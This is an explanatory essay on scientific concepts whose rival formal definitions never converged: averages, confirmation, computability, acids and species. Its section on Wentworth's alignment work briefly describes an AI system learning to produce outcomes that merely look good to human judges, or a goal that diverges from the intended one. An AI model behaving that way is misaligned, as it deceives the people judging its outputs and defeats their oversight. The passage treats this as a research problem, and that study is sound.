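# Scientific concepts whose rival formal definitions never converged

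## What it means to define a concept formally and for definitions to agree

Scientists often take a word already in use, such as *average*, *probability* or *complexity*, and give it a formal definition, which is a mathematically exact condition or quantity meant to represent the informal concept. Sometimes independent definitions of a word prove equivalent, as they did when several logicians defined computability in the 1930s. But scientists still use many other words under rival definitions, meaning formal definitions of the same word that are not equivalent. Taylor and Vickers (2017) observe that philosophers of science now often credit important concepts, including *species*, with several distinct meanings, none of which is the correct or best one. Philosophers dispute whether lasting disagreement over a definition is a symptom of a confused concept or normal for a word that serves several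 purposes.

The average is a familiar case in which definitions disagree harmlessly. Suppose five people earn 20, 20, 30, 40 and 390. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 100. The median, the middle value when the incomes are in order, is 30. The mode, the most frequent value, is 20. Nobody asks which of these is the true average, because they have different uses. A tax office that needs the group's total income can multiply the mean by the number of people to get 500. Someone who wants to know what the person in the middle earns needs the median, and a shoemaker who can stock only one size needs the mode of customers' sizes.

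The mean, median and mode are the best guesses under different rules of a guessing game. A player names one number for all five incomes and receives a penalty for each income the guess misses. The mean gives the smallest total penalty if each penalty is the square of the distance between the guess and the income, the median if it is the distance itself, and the mode if it is the same for every miss.

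The three averages also have a shared core of theorems that hold under all three definitions. Each average lies between the lowest income and the highest, and if everyone gets a raise of 10, each goes up by 10. A bridge theorem relates two of the definitions to each other. For example, the mean and the median never differ by more than one standard deviation (here the gap is 70 and the standard deviation about 145). Other conclusions are definition-sensitive, meaning that they depend on which definition is used. If the top income rises from 390 to 890, the mean doubles to 200 while the median and the mode do not change, so "average income doubled" is true under only one of the three definitions.

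### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of how an exact concept replaces an inexact one, a process he called explication. Carnap (1950) set four requirements for the new concept in *O explikaci*, the Czech edition of the first chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. It must be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most of the cases where people have used it. It must be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It must be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating general truths, which are empirical laws in the sciences and theorems in logic. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap emphasizes that all four are matters of degree. Simplicity matters least and is little more than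 a tie-breaker.

Carnap's example was *fish*, which in older usage meant roughly an animal that lives in water, and so included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap labeled *piscis*, covering cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates that have gills throughout life. They changed a rule of language rather than correcting a mistake about whales, though facts about animals motivated the change. Carnap pointed out that they could have built an equally exact concept that included whales. They preferred *piscis* because the animals it covers have much more in common, so more general statements are true of them. Since the starting concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

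Similarity gave way to fruitfulness in the case of fish, but it doesn't always have to give way so far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the 2006 definition of *planet* as a largely unproblematic example. Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. All of the nine familiar planets except Pluto kept their status. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness inherently conflict, because a new concept is worth having for the knowledge that the old one could not provide, and it can lead to such knowledge only where the two concepts differ. This is probably too strong as a general rule. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual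 Re-engineering*, allows for explications that apply to exactly the same things as the old concept but are still useful because they tie it into a wider theory. Still, similarity and fruitfulness do conflict in most empirical cases, and fruitfulness can itself divide into two kinds.

Ecology has an example of this. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, compares two definitions of the stability of an ecological community. The first comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Write x(t) for the state of the community at time t (the abundance of each species, for instance) and x* for an equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a community that starts within δ of x* stays within ε of it at all later times. Roughly, small pushes have small effects. The second, which the ecologist David Tilman published in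 1999, is temporal stability. For species with biomasses B₁ to Bₙ, and with B̄ᵢ for the average of Bᵢ over the period of study, it is

S = (B̄₁ + … + B̄ₙ) / √( Σ Var(Bᵢ) + Σ Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) ), where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The denominator is the standard deviation of the total biomass. A meadow with an average biomass of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 5.

These definitions can disagree completely. A community left undisturbed at a precarious equilibrium, like a pencil balanced on its point, hardly fluctuates, so it scores high on Tilman's measure of temporal stability even though its equilibrium is not Lyapunov stable. In the textbook Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, yet populations that start well away from it cycle forever and can score low. Both definitions are exact, but each has drawbacks. Lyapunov stability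 has a well-developed theory, but accurate models of real communities are rare, and without one an ecologist would have to observe a community indefinitely after a single disturbance, even though more disturbances keep occurring. Temporal stability requires only biomass measurements, but it has no comparable theory and does not take into account how a community responds to disturbance, which Justus regards as apparently indispensable to the idea of stability.

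Justus concludes that several explications of one concept can be worth having even if the original word was not ambiguous. Brun reaches a similar conclusion because there is no exact rule for weighing the requirements for an explication against one another, so in general we should not expect one candidate to beat all the rest. Some candidates are still unacceptable. Brun's example is a definition of mineral hardness that classifies diamonds as soft.

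The best-known objection to replacing ordinary concepts with exact ones came from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1963 that an exact substitute changes the subject and so doesn't help someone puzzled by the ordinary concept. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, and that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome (a precision slicing instrument) of evading the problem of how to use the pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate because Strawson's philosopher has a question about the ordinary word, while the bacteriologist never had one about the pocketknife. Maher's more modest defense is that trying to state a question exactly often reveals that the original was ambiguous or incomplete, and that a proof about the exact version can be translated back and checked against ordinary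 understanding. On this view, a formal definition replaces the ordinary concept only for certain purposes, so fishmongers can keep using the everyday word "fish" and people can say "John will probably be late" without giving a number.

### How two definitions can be related

The relation between two exact definitions of a word is a mathematical matter. The definitions are equivalent if they apply to exactly the same things. Under one definition, a whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and itself divide it. Under another, it is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Euclid's results show that these definitions are equivalent. Convergence, which logicians also call confluence, occurs when people separately propose definitions that prove equivalent.

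Equivalence can fail when someone widens the domain. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole numbers, 2 still has no proper divisors, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. It therefore meets one condition for being prime and fails the other, and algebraists use a separate word for each condition. The philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, describes the same pattern for ordinary words, whose rival definitions agree on the common cases and disagree on unusual ones that nobody had in mind.

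One definition may be stronger than the other, so that whatever meets the first also meets the second. Every uniformly continuous function is continuous, but x² on the real line is continuous without being uniformly continuous. For a given limit on the output error, uniform continuity requires a single limit on the input error that works at every point, while continuity lets the input limit shrink as the curve steepens. D'Ambrosio's example is manipulation, which one definition restricts to intentional acts and a broader one does not.

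Definitions may also form a family, with one member for each value of a parameter. An example is the power mean of positive numbers, ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), where p is the parameter. For the five incomes, p = 1 gives the ordinary mean of 100, p = 2 gives about 176 and p = −1 gives about 31. The members differ in an orderly way, because the value never falls as p rises.

Two definitions may also be approximately equal. The number of decimal digits in a whole number n and the logarithm log₁₀ n both measure how long n is. They never differ by more than 1, so for large n the choice between them hardly matters.

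Finally, two definitions may be unrelated, meaning that neither implies nor approximates the other. One example comes from Carnap's own subject, the confirmation of hypotheses by evidence. On the absolute definition, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold, say 0.9. On the incremental definition, E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. Evidence that raises the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.10 therefore confirms H only on the incremental definition, while evidence that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms H only on the absolute one.

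In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. If a hypothesis implies the evidence, the evidence seems to confirm the hypothesis, so a statement A confirms "A and B", where B is any unrelated statement. If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it seems to confirm whatever the hypothesis implies, so A also confirms B. This argument confuses incremental confirmation with absolute confirmation. The first principle holds for incremental confirmation (leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1) and the second for absolute confirmation, but neither definition supports both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap later admitted that he had blurred the distinction in parts of his 1950 book.

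Two definitions can have no instance in common and still agree on everything that matters. Ernst Zermelo identified the number two with the set {{∅}}, and John von Neumann identified it with {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. Zero is a member of two on von Neumann's definition but not on Zermelo's. This difference doesn't matter in arithmetic, because both definitions yield the same arithmetic. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine similarly argued that any definition of the ordered pair (x, y) will serve if it guarantees that two pairs are equal only when their first members are equal and their second members are equal.

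### Usefulness, and three kinds of non-convergence

In this report, a concept is scientifically useful if it supports theorems, predictions, measurements or techniques that people with different definitions of it accept. This is broader than Carnap's fruitfulness, which depends on the number of general statements a concept makes possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap did not explain how to count these statements, even though trivial rewording can multiply them endlessly. Justus adds testability, ease of measurement and theoretical unification as criteria, partly because it is doubtful that biology and psychology have many laws to count.

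The acceptance condition keeps each camp from citing only results that matter under its own definition. Averages meet it easily, because even someone who firmly prefers the median agrees that the mean times the number of earners gives total income. Acceptance is not enough by itself, since whole communities can share an error, so the theorem must still be proved and the prediction must still come true.

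"The definitions never converged" can describe three different situations. In one, people agree on what they want to measure but not on a formula for it. Philosophers who accept the incremental definition of confirmation still need a measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Two candidates are the difference P(H | E) − P(H) and the ratio P(H | E)/P(H), which can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a difference of 0.09 and a ratio of 10, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a difference of 0.4 and a ratio of 1.8.

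For some concepts, people agree on the formula but dispute its interpretation. Probability is the standard example. Nearly everyone calculates with the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, but they may still disagree about whether the resulting numbers describe evidence, belief or the world. Carnap held that there were two concepts of probability, one logical and one statistical. Even the agreement on the formula is not quite complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), several leading interpretations fail to satisfy all of Kolmogorov's axioms, while length, suitably scaled, satisfies them but is not a kind of probability.

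In the remaining situation, people disagree about what the concept is for. Brun mentions the botanist's *berry*, which includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries. This definition is of little use to a cook, but cooks and botanists rarely need to agree on one. Such differences cause more trouble within a single field. D'Ambrosio defined manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence in order to connect it with an existing theory of conversation. Colleagues responded with many counterexamples, each with a different definition in mind. D'Ambrosio came to think that such counterexamples often rest on a mistake, since no one definition is uniquely correct. That goes a little far if it means that counterexamples never count, as Brun's soft diamonds show. But it is clear what a counterexample counts against only once both sides have said what they want the definition to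 do.

Stating a definition's purpose is also a practical way to tell the three situations apart. The dispute over the five incomes disappears once someone explains what the figure is for. With measures of confirmation, people can still disagree about which formula serves the purpose better. Two statisticians may want a probability for the same decision, calculate the same number, and still disagree about what it measures.

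## The view that a sound concept has one right formal definition

Many logicians treat convergence as evidence that a definition is right. A stronger view is that every sound concept has one right formal definition, whether or not anyone has found it. Computability is the best case for this view. In the 1920s David Hilbert asked for an effective method of deciding whether any statement of first-order logic is valid. Informally, an effective method is one that a clerk could carry out with pencil and paper by following fixed instructions, without ingenuity. To prove that no such method existed, a logician would first need an exact definition of "effective method".

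### How the definitions came to agree

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, worked with the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and computing means substituting arguments into functions. For example, the number 3 is the instruction to apply a function three times, and doubling n means applying the function n times and then n times again. A function on whole numbers is λ-definable if some expression in this notation turns the numeral for each input into the numeral for the correct output.

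Kurt Gödel developed a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand and called a function general recursive if its values follow by substitution from a finite set of equations. For doubling, the equations could be d(0) = 0 and d(n + 1) = d(n) + 2. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. To double a row of strokes, the machine crosses off a stroke, adds a new mark at the end of the row, and repeats these steps until it has crossed off all the original strokes. The row then has twice as many marks as it had at the start.

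Chen (2026) recounts in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* that Church had almost convinced himself that the λ-calculus could not even define the predecessor function, which takes n to n − 1. His student Stephen Kleene found a definition in 1932. After that, every calculable function that the Princeton group tried was λ-definable, and Church proposed that every effectively calculable function is.

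Church proposed defining effective calculability as λ-definability, which Gödel called "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it. Gödel presented general recursiveness in lectures in 1934, though he was not convinced that it covered every possible recursion, and Church and Kleene proved it equivalent to λ-definability. Turing published his machines in 1936 and, after learning of Church's work, quickly proved that they computed exactly the λ-definable functions. Emil Post described a very similar device the same year and predicted that it would prove equivalent too.

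The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the informal concept, so that a Turing machine can compute every function that a clerk can compute by an effective method. Logicians drew different conclusions from the agreement between the definitions. Church took it as a further reason to think that they were as general as the ordinary understanding of calculability allowed. Kleene wrote in 1952 that it strongly indicated that this class of functions was fundamental, which is a weaker claim than the thesis. By 1946 Gödel had changed his mind and credited Turing with an "absolute" definition, one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. According to Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Post regarded Church's proposal as a working hypothesis and complained that calling it a "definition" masked this.

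### Testing the argument from convergence

The argument has four premises:

1. Several people tried to define the same informal concept.
2. They worked independently, starting from different ideas.
3. Their definitions pick out exactly the same functions.
4. Independent attempts would be unlikely to agree exactly unless they had captured the concept.

The conclusion is that they probably did capture it. Nobody disputes the third premise, which is a theorem. The strength of the evidence depends on the second. Suppose a wrong definition has a one in ten chance of matching an earlier wrong definition. If four people work independently and the first is wrong, the chance that the other three all make the same mistake is one in a thousand. But if all four start from the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be close to one, and the last three definitions add almost no evidence to the first.

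It is safer to count two or three of the 1936 definitions by Turing, Church, Kleene and Post as independent than to count all four, as Copeland and Shagrir do. Turing's is the clearest independent attempt. Kleene worked on both λ-definability and recursive functions, Gödel lectured on his definition at Princeton after rejecting Church's, and Post already knew that those two definitions were equivalent when he published his own. Contact between these logicians could influence which definitions they proposed, but it could not make those definitions equivalent.

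The definitions also share assumptions, since all of them describe step-by-step work on finite strings of discrete symbols, with no limit on time or memory. This surely explains part of the agreement, but it does little harm to the original thesis, because the same assumptions belong to the concept of what a clerk could compute with unlimited time and paper. They become a problem when people extend the thesis to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that some claims that now go by this name are at best very distantly related to the original. One such claim is that a Turing machine can compute the behavior of every physical system. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can lead from computable initial conditions to uncomputable behavior, though nobody knows whether those initial conditions are physically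 possible. The agreement of the 1930s has no bearing on whether every physical system is computable, because none of the definitions was about physical systems in general.

Complexity theorists often say that all "reasonable" models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that a task that takes t steps on one model takes at most some fixed power of t steps on another. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) calls this criterion of reasonableness ambiguous. If theorists count a model as reasonable partly because it agrees with the others, their reasoning is circular and the agreement is no longer evidence.

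The fourth premise is the weakest, because definitions can agree on the wrong class. A function is primitive recursive if one can build it from a few trivial functions by substitution and a simple kind of recursion, in which each value depends on the one before. A programming language whose only loops fix the number of repetitions before they start can compute exactly the same functions. These two quite different definitions agree on one natural class, but the class leaves out some functions that a clerk could compute, such as Ackermann's function, which grows faster than any function in the class. Random sequences raise a similar difficulty, since several inequivalent definitions of randomness each have equivalent formulations of their own. Convergence is therefore good evidence that a class of functions is fundamental, in Kleene's sense, but weaker evidence that it is the class people had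 in mind.

### What Turing's analysis added

Gödel's early dissatisfaction with the λ-calculus as a definition of effective calculability was reasonable, because the λ-calculus could express every calculable function anyone had thought of, but this gave no reason why a method nobody had thought of should also fit. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes a report that Gödel suggested instead stating axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and working from those.

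Turing based his definition of computability on what a human clerk can do in a single step. He assumed that the clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view determine what happens next. The clerk can see only a limited number of symbols at once and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. Each step changes at most one symbol, and the clerk has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing then showed that one of his machines can imitate any clerk who works within these five constraints, using one or more of its own steps for each of the clerk's. So if the constraints are right, the definition covers every method a clerk could follow, including methods not yet invented.

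Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, compares the convergence of definitions of computability with the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin collected many different experiments that gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. But chemists had reached a similar agreement about atomic weights by 1860 without settling whether atoms were real. On the reading Chen follows, Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, was a new and more direct kind of evidence. Turing's analysis had the same role for computability, identifying what the other definitions were converging on.

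Other writers rank the evidence the same way. Copeland and Shagrir note that textbooks usually support the thesis by citing convergence and the lack of counterexamples, both of which are "merely inductive", whereas Turing's argument is deductive. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* applies this ranking to the claim that the practically solvable problems are those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The paper objects that the literature supports this claim only with equivalences, although the claim needs an analysis like Turing's.

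A deduction depends on its premises, however, and Turing himself wrote that all arguments for his thesis were bound to be "appeals to intuition". Logicians still disagree about whether anyone could prove it. Elliott Mendelson saw no obstacle in principle, since mathematicians match informal notions with exact ones elsewhere, for example when they define a function as a set of ordered pairs. László Kalmár thought that no exact definition should replace effective calculability, because what falls under it keeps changing as mathematics develops. His objection would count against the whole idea of a right definition, but it is hard to support in this case, because mathematics has changed a great deal since 1936 without producing an accepted counterexample to the thesis.

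Convergence also helps check the analysis. Turing gave his machine a one-dimensional tape, although clerks write on two-dimensional sheets, and let it change only one symbol at a time. Machines with two-dimensional tapes, and machines that change some larger fixed number of symbols per step, compute the same functions, so the thesis does not depend on these details. The analysis and the convergence together support the thesis much more strongly than either does alone.

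### What else convergence is good for

Mathematicians often cite convergence for reasons other than capturing an informal concept. Chen (2026) distinguishes three, including that convergence can prompt conjectures and assure rigor. Post, for example, expected his device to match the earlier definitions. As for rigor, a mathematician who describes an algorithm in plain words can trust that a formal version exists, because so many styles of description have turned out to be translatable. This works even in the study of computations with infinitely many steps, where there is no everyday concept to capture.

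The view remains useful only for showing that a result does not depend on how someone encoded the problem. Finding a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point in a network exactly once, is a famously hard problem. It becomes easy if whoever writes down the network lists the points in the order of such a path, because the encoding then contains the answer. This problem actually arose in quantum computing. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined quantum Turing machines without restricting the amplitudes, the numbers that govern the machine's transitions. Leonard Adleman and colleagues showed that such machines could decide uncomputable questions, because the answers could be hidden in the digits of an amplitude. Bernstein and Vazirani's 1997 version therefore allowed only amplitudes that a computer can calculate efficiently.

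Chen uses the distinction to settle a dispute about proofs that appeal to the Church–Turing thesis. Some logicians say that such appeals only save the trouble of writing out details, while Luca San Mauro replies that they express the deeper point that computability does not depend on a formalism. Chen answers that both sides are right, because those logicians are talking about rigor and San Mauro is talking about encoding.

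Chen leaves the discussion of convergence as evidence of correctness to a second paper. Chen's CV listed that paper as a manuscript in progress in March 2026, and in June Chen's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, showed only the first part. Chen's dissertation contains what looks like an early version. Chen argues there that a surprising equivalence can show that a subject is worth pursuing even if no informal concept lies behind it, which counts against the view that convergence always points to one right definition.

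### Definitions that survive optimization

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), has a different reason for wanting right definitions. *Why Agent Foundations?* starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. Its example is a story about a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded weight.

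An AI system trained on human judgments of which outcomes are good may learn to produce outcomes that merely look good, because people sometimes mistake bad outcomes for good ones. Even if the judgments are perfect, the system may learn a goal that matches them in training but differs elsewhere. Either error can seem small until a powerful system optimizes hard for the wrong thing. Wentworth therefore wants "true names", mathematical definitions that still work as intended when something optimizes against them. A true name for *goal*, for example, might let researchers inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair sees a precedent in computer science, where a good definition of computation let researchers study the subject without worrying about what computers are made of.

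Wentworth's main example is a device that might leak secrets through radio signals. Its designers could require zero correlation between the radio signal and the device's internal signals. But correlation measures only how well a straight line fits the relation between two quantities. Suppose the internal signal X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the radio signal Y is X². The correlation is zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Yet an eavesdropper who receives 4 knows that X is 2 or −2, and one who receives 1 knows that X is 1 or −1. Either way, the eavesdropper learns one of the two bits of information in X.

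The designers could instead require zero mutual information, where the mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ], with the sum running over all pairs of values.

In the example this equals 1 bit. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, meaning that seeing Y does not change the probability of any value of X. An eavesdropper then cannot learn anything about X by processing Y, because processing a signal never adds information about its source.

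Some readers objected that a finite sample cannot confirm zero mutual information. If two unrelated fair coins both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those three flips is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. This is a good objection to measuring leakage by sampling alone, but designers can also reason from how a device works. If they add a random secret bit to each bit of a message and never reuse the secret bits, the result is provably independent of the message. The proof assumes that the secret bits are random and that the device has no other leaks.

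The value does not have to be exactly zero, either. If the mutual information between a secret fair bit and the radio signal is at most 0.0001 bits, an eavesdropper can guess the bit correctly at most about 50.6 percent of the time. In reply to the objection, Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is a problem with proxies that fail badly somewhere, not with proxies that are slightly inaccurate everywhere. If every option's score is within 1 point of its true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 2 points worse than the best one.

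More seriously, the definition has to cover everything the eavesdropper knows. Suppose the secret is a random bit K, the device's electricity use reveals another random bit E, and the radio signal is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Neither E nor the radio signal alone carries any information about K, but together they reveal it completely. The designers therefore need zero mutual information between K and the pair of signals. Mutual information can still express this requirement, but only after someone has worked out which variables to apply it to.

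Wentworth's example refutes the idea that every definition must fail under optimization. It does not show that goals or human values have definitions this good, or that a robust definition must be the only one. Cryptographers also use a weaker standard of secrecy, under which a coded message may contain information about the original as long as no feasible computation can extract it. Both standards are exact, and each holds up against the adversaries it covers, so robustness under optimization can't by itself determine one right definition of secrecy.

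### A recipe for finding such definitions

*3C's* sets out Wentworth's recipe for finding true names, with purpose as the example. The first step, cognition, is to ask what someone believes about a heart when they say its purpose is to pump blood. The proposed answer is that they believe some process optimized the heart for pumping blood.

The next step is convergence, which here means that different people recognize the same pattern, not that different definitions prove equivalent. People could tell that herons were somehow optimized long before they knew about evolution, so the evidence must be visible in the heron and its surroundings. The post's tentative candidate for this evidence is that many parts of the heron are in unlikely states that all point in a consistent direction. A researcher would then need to define this pattern precisely and show that many different minds would recognize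 it.

The last step, corroboration, checks that the pattern is the intended one by deriving other properties people expect it to have. For the concept of purpose, this would mean proving that the pattern occurs in roughly the systems that some process has optimized. If the proof fails, the researcher revises the definition, the model of cognition or the original intuition. The post recommends the recipe for concepts that people already communicate about successfully, and does not claim to have completed it for purpose.

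Requiring a definition to explain why people share the concept and to support further theorems is more demanding than requiring definitions to agree. But this standard assumes that people who use the same word are tracking the same pattern. If biologists and engineers recognize different patterns as purpose, the method may produce a different good definition for each group.

### When two agents must share a concept

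In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result meant for the convergence step. Latent variables are the hidden quantities a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. Two agents, Alice and Bob, can make identical predictions while using different latent variables. The result addresses when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

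The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide what they see into those two parts. It also assumes that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, which means that once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

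Suppose two newspapers print the same winning lottery number and otherwise have nothing in common. The number is a natural latent because it can be worked out from either paper (the redundancy condition) and accounts for everything the papers share. If Alice uses the number as her latent variable, Bob might use a more complicated one, such as the number together with the first paper's crossword. But any variable that explains why the papers agree must include the winning number, so Alice's variable can always be worked out from Bob's. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use the whole of either paper as his variable, and Alice's would still have to be recoverable from it.

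If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling. The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches nearly always have the same majority outcome. On average, the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem covers only variables that the observations determine at least approximately. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in a proof meant to extend it to variables with some randomness of their own, so that problem remains open.

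Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two witnesses each answer yes or no and agree 90 percent of the time, with every combination of answers possible. A variable that can be determined from either answer alone must have the same value in all four cases, and a constant cannot explain why the witnesses usually agree. Alice and Bob could then predict the answers equally well with latent variables that neither can translate into the other's. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that the agents can translate a variable, not that the variable is what people mean by *goal* or *purpose*.

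### Concepts whose definitions have not converged

Someone who thinks every sound concept has one right definition can explain a lack of convergence in two ways. The right definition may not have been found yet. Computability was in this position in 1933, and the physicist Seth Lloyd suggested something similar about complexity when he compared its many measures with electromagnetism before Maxwell's equations. Or the word may never have stood for a single concept, in which case each of its meanings needs a separate definition.

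Both explanations are sometimes correct, but together they can fit any outcome, because defenders of the view can always extend a failed search or split a word again when its definitions still disagree. To make the view testable, they would have to say in advance what the right definition must achieve, as Gödel did when he asked for axioms that expressed the accepted properties of calculability. They would also have to say what would persuade them to stop looking. One possible reason to stop is a proof like the one for the witnesses, where no variable meets the conditions exactly.

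*Average* is clearly better split into several concepts, and a defender of the view can say that each is sound and has its own right definition. But the defender then no longer claims that a useful scientific word needs a single definition, only that each of its uses does.

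## The view that several definitions can be legitimate

Pluralism is the view that one term can have several legitimate definitions, none of them privileged. Pluralists can accept that logicians found the right definition of computability and still doubt that most concepts have a single right definition. Taylor and Vickers list twenty terms, including *acid*, *memory*, *health* and *scientific method*, for which scholars accept pluralism or take it seriously. They also explain how a search for one right definition tends to produce several.

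### How a search for one definition ends with several

People searching for a definition usually start by asking "What is x?" and test the answers with counterexamples. A definition fails if it leaves out something that is certainly an x or includes something that certainly is not. For example, "unmarried man" is a poor definition of *bachelor* because it includes the Pope. Taylor and Vickers expect nearly every definition to fail in one of these ways. They rely on a broad consensus in psychology and philosophy that people's concepts do not consist of definitions.

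As failed definitions accumulate, people start to judge them by what they are useful for. A definition that fails in general often still works for the cases its author had in mind. Karl Popper held that scientists try to refute bold hypotheses, and Thomas Kuhn held that they mostly solve puzzles within an accepted framework. Each account fits some episodes in the history of science but not others. Popper's remains useful for describing the episodes it fits, even after people stop treating it as a general account of the scientific method.

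Taylor and Vickers think that judging definitions by their usefulness will rarely single out one as the most useful for everything, because a word enters a science when researchers know only a few of the relevant phenomena. Researchers later discover closely related but slightly different phenomena and stretch the word to cover them. A biologist who builds artificial cells may define life by the capacity to evolve, since evolution can be observed in a laboratory. That definition is much less useful to scientists looking for life on another planet, because their search will end long before they could see anything evolve. The term *boiled egg* has kept a single meaning only because no theory depends on it.

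Taylor and Vickers conclude that anyone who believes a term has one right definition must say where this process fails. There is a good answer for computability, because nobody has produced an accepted counterexample to the 1936 definitions. The evidence for the first stage also comes mainly from everyday concepts such as *bachelor*. Mathematicians can stipulate what a technical term means, and a stipulated definition has no counterexamples. For formal definitions, the argument therefore depends mostly on whether more than one is useful, which can differ from term to term.

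### Acids and species

Chemists use three main definitions of *acid*. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius defined acids as substances that release hydrogen ions in water. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry independently proposed that an acid is anything that gives a hydrogen ion (a bare proton) to another substance. The same year Gilbert Lewis suggested that an acid is anything that forms a bond by accepting a pair of electrons.

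Hydrogen chloride in water is an acid under Arrhenius's definition, and also under the Brønsted–Lowry definition, because it gives its proton to the water. When hydrogen chloride gas meets ammonia gas, it gives its proton to the ammonia and the two form a white smoke. The Brønsted–Lowry definition covers this reaction, but Arrhenius's does not because no water is present. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen but accepts a pair of electrons from ammonia, so it is an acid only under Lewis's definition.

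The widest definition is not the best for every purpose. The Brønsted–Lowry definition comes with a scale of strength in water. For an acid HA that leaves A⁻ behind when it gives up its proton, the strength is

Kₐ = [H₃O⁺][A⁻] / [HA], where the square brackets stand for concentrations.

For acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, Kₐ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A chemist can use this to calculate that in a 0.1 molar solution about one molecule in 75 has lost its proton, which makes the pH about 2.9. Lewis acids have no such single scale, because their order of strength depends on what they react with. Boron trifluoride binds dimethyl ether more strongly than borane does, but borane binds dimethyl sulfide more strongly. But Lewis's definition helps explain why aluminum chloride, which also has no hydrogen, is a good catalyst for attaching carbon chains to benzene. It accepts electrons from a chlorine atom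 at the end of the chain and pulls the chlorine away, leaving the chain ready to react.

Chemists once assumed that there was a single correct definition of an acid, but according to Taylor and Vickers they now universally accept several acid concepts. This causes few problems, because a chemist who prefers one definition can still use results stated in terms of another. For example, a chemist whose definition excludes aluminum chloride can still use the fact that it accepts electrons.

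*Species* is a harder case, because its definitions can divide the same organisms in different ways. The biologist Ernst Mayr championed defining a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other such groups. This fits a standard account of how new species arise, in which a barrier such as a mountain range separates two populations, few genes pass between them, and they grow apart until they can no longer interbreed. The philosopher of biology Brigandt mentions in *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?* that the definition also helped biologists understand the distribution of malaria in Europe by separating two populations of *Anopheles* mosquitoes.

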